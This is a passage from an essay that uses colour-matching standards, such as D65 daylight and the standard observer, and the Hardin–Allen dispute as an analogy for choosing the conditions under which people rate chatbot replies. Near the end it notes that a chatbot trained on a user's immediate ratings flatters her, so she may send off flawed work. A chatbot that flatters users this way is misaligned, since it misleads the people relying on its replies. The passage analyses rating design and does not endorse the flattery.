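Two paint samples can match under a shop's lights but look different at home. Manufacturers therefore compare colours under a standard light, such as D65, which represents average daylight. They also use a standard observer, a numerical description of how a typical eye responds to light. These standards work well, and people may naturally assume that they show objects' real colours.

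The philosopher C. L. Hardin disputes this in Munsell Color's *Three Concepts of Color*. He points out that the "normal" observer is a statistical idea, and that people who pass every test for colour blindness still see colours differently. When they pick the green sample that looks neither yellowish nor bluish under D65, their choices span a surprisingly wide range. Hardin quotes a rough estimate that a perfect match for the average observer would dissatisfy 90% of actual observers. Eyes evolved to be good enough to find ripe fruit among leaves, which doesn't require people to agree closely. So he thinks the question of who sees colours as they really are may have no meaningful answer.

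The same problem affects lighting. Allen's *In Defence of Natural Daylight* describes an imaginary world like ours except that orange sodium street lamps are the usual source of light. Its inhabitants could call sodium light normal and insist that it shows the real colours of things. If we prefer daylight only because it is common here, our position is no better than theirs.

Allen thinks there is a better reason to favour daylight. He assumes that colours don't depend on observers, and that an object's colour depends on how much light its surface reflects at each wavelength. A lamp that emits hardly any light at some wavelengths can't show how much the surface reflects at those wavelengths. If Allen's assumptions are right, there is a special reason to think daylight reveals real colours. According to a summary of Hardin's argument from the MIT Open Learning Library, Hardin rejects the view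 that colours are physical properties of this kind, or depend on such properties alone.

The dispute over which rating conditions are right closely resembles the one about moral facts. In both cases, one set of conditions can be better than another if there is something independent of people's reactions for it to reveal. For color, an instrument can measure how much light a surface reflects without anyone looking at it, but there is no comparable instrument to determine whether flattery is a good reply.

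### Conventions and moral choices

Paint manufacturers don't need to know whether Allen or Hardin is right. Buyers and sellers both want the samples to match, and either would accept a slightly different standard daylight if everyone else used it. This makes the current standard, D65, largely a convention, like which side of the road a country drives on. Each country has to choose a side, but its drivers have no reason to object if another country chooses differently.

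A choice of standard stops being merely conventional when it makes some people worse off and they could reasonably object. This can happen even with colour standards. If an engineer used the standard observer to choose colours for warning lights, colour-blind drivers might be unable to tell the lights apart. They could fairly complain even if the engineer had followed the standard correctly. The NOAA panel's preference for low estimates was never merely conventional, because it affected how much money one side would owe the other.

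Some parts of a rating context are conventions in this sense. It hardly matters whether the first reply appears on the left or right, as long as the developer varies the positions so that neither reply benefits. Other parts that look equally technical can change the outcome. For example, scores and pairwise choices can produce different winners, so a developer who picks one for convenience may also be deciding which replies users get.

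The timing of the woman's ratings is clearly not a convention. If the developer uses her immediate ratings, the chatbot flatters her and she may send off work with a mistake in it, whereas using her later ratings gets her the correction, perhaps on a night when she wanted comfort. She could reasonably object to either result. Unlike the two sides in an oil-spill case, she usually can't approve the conditions before the developer collects the ratings.
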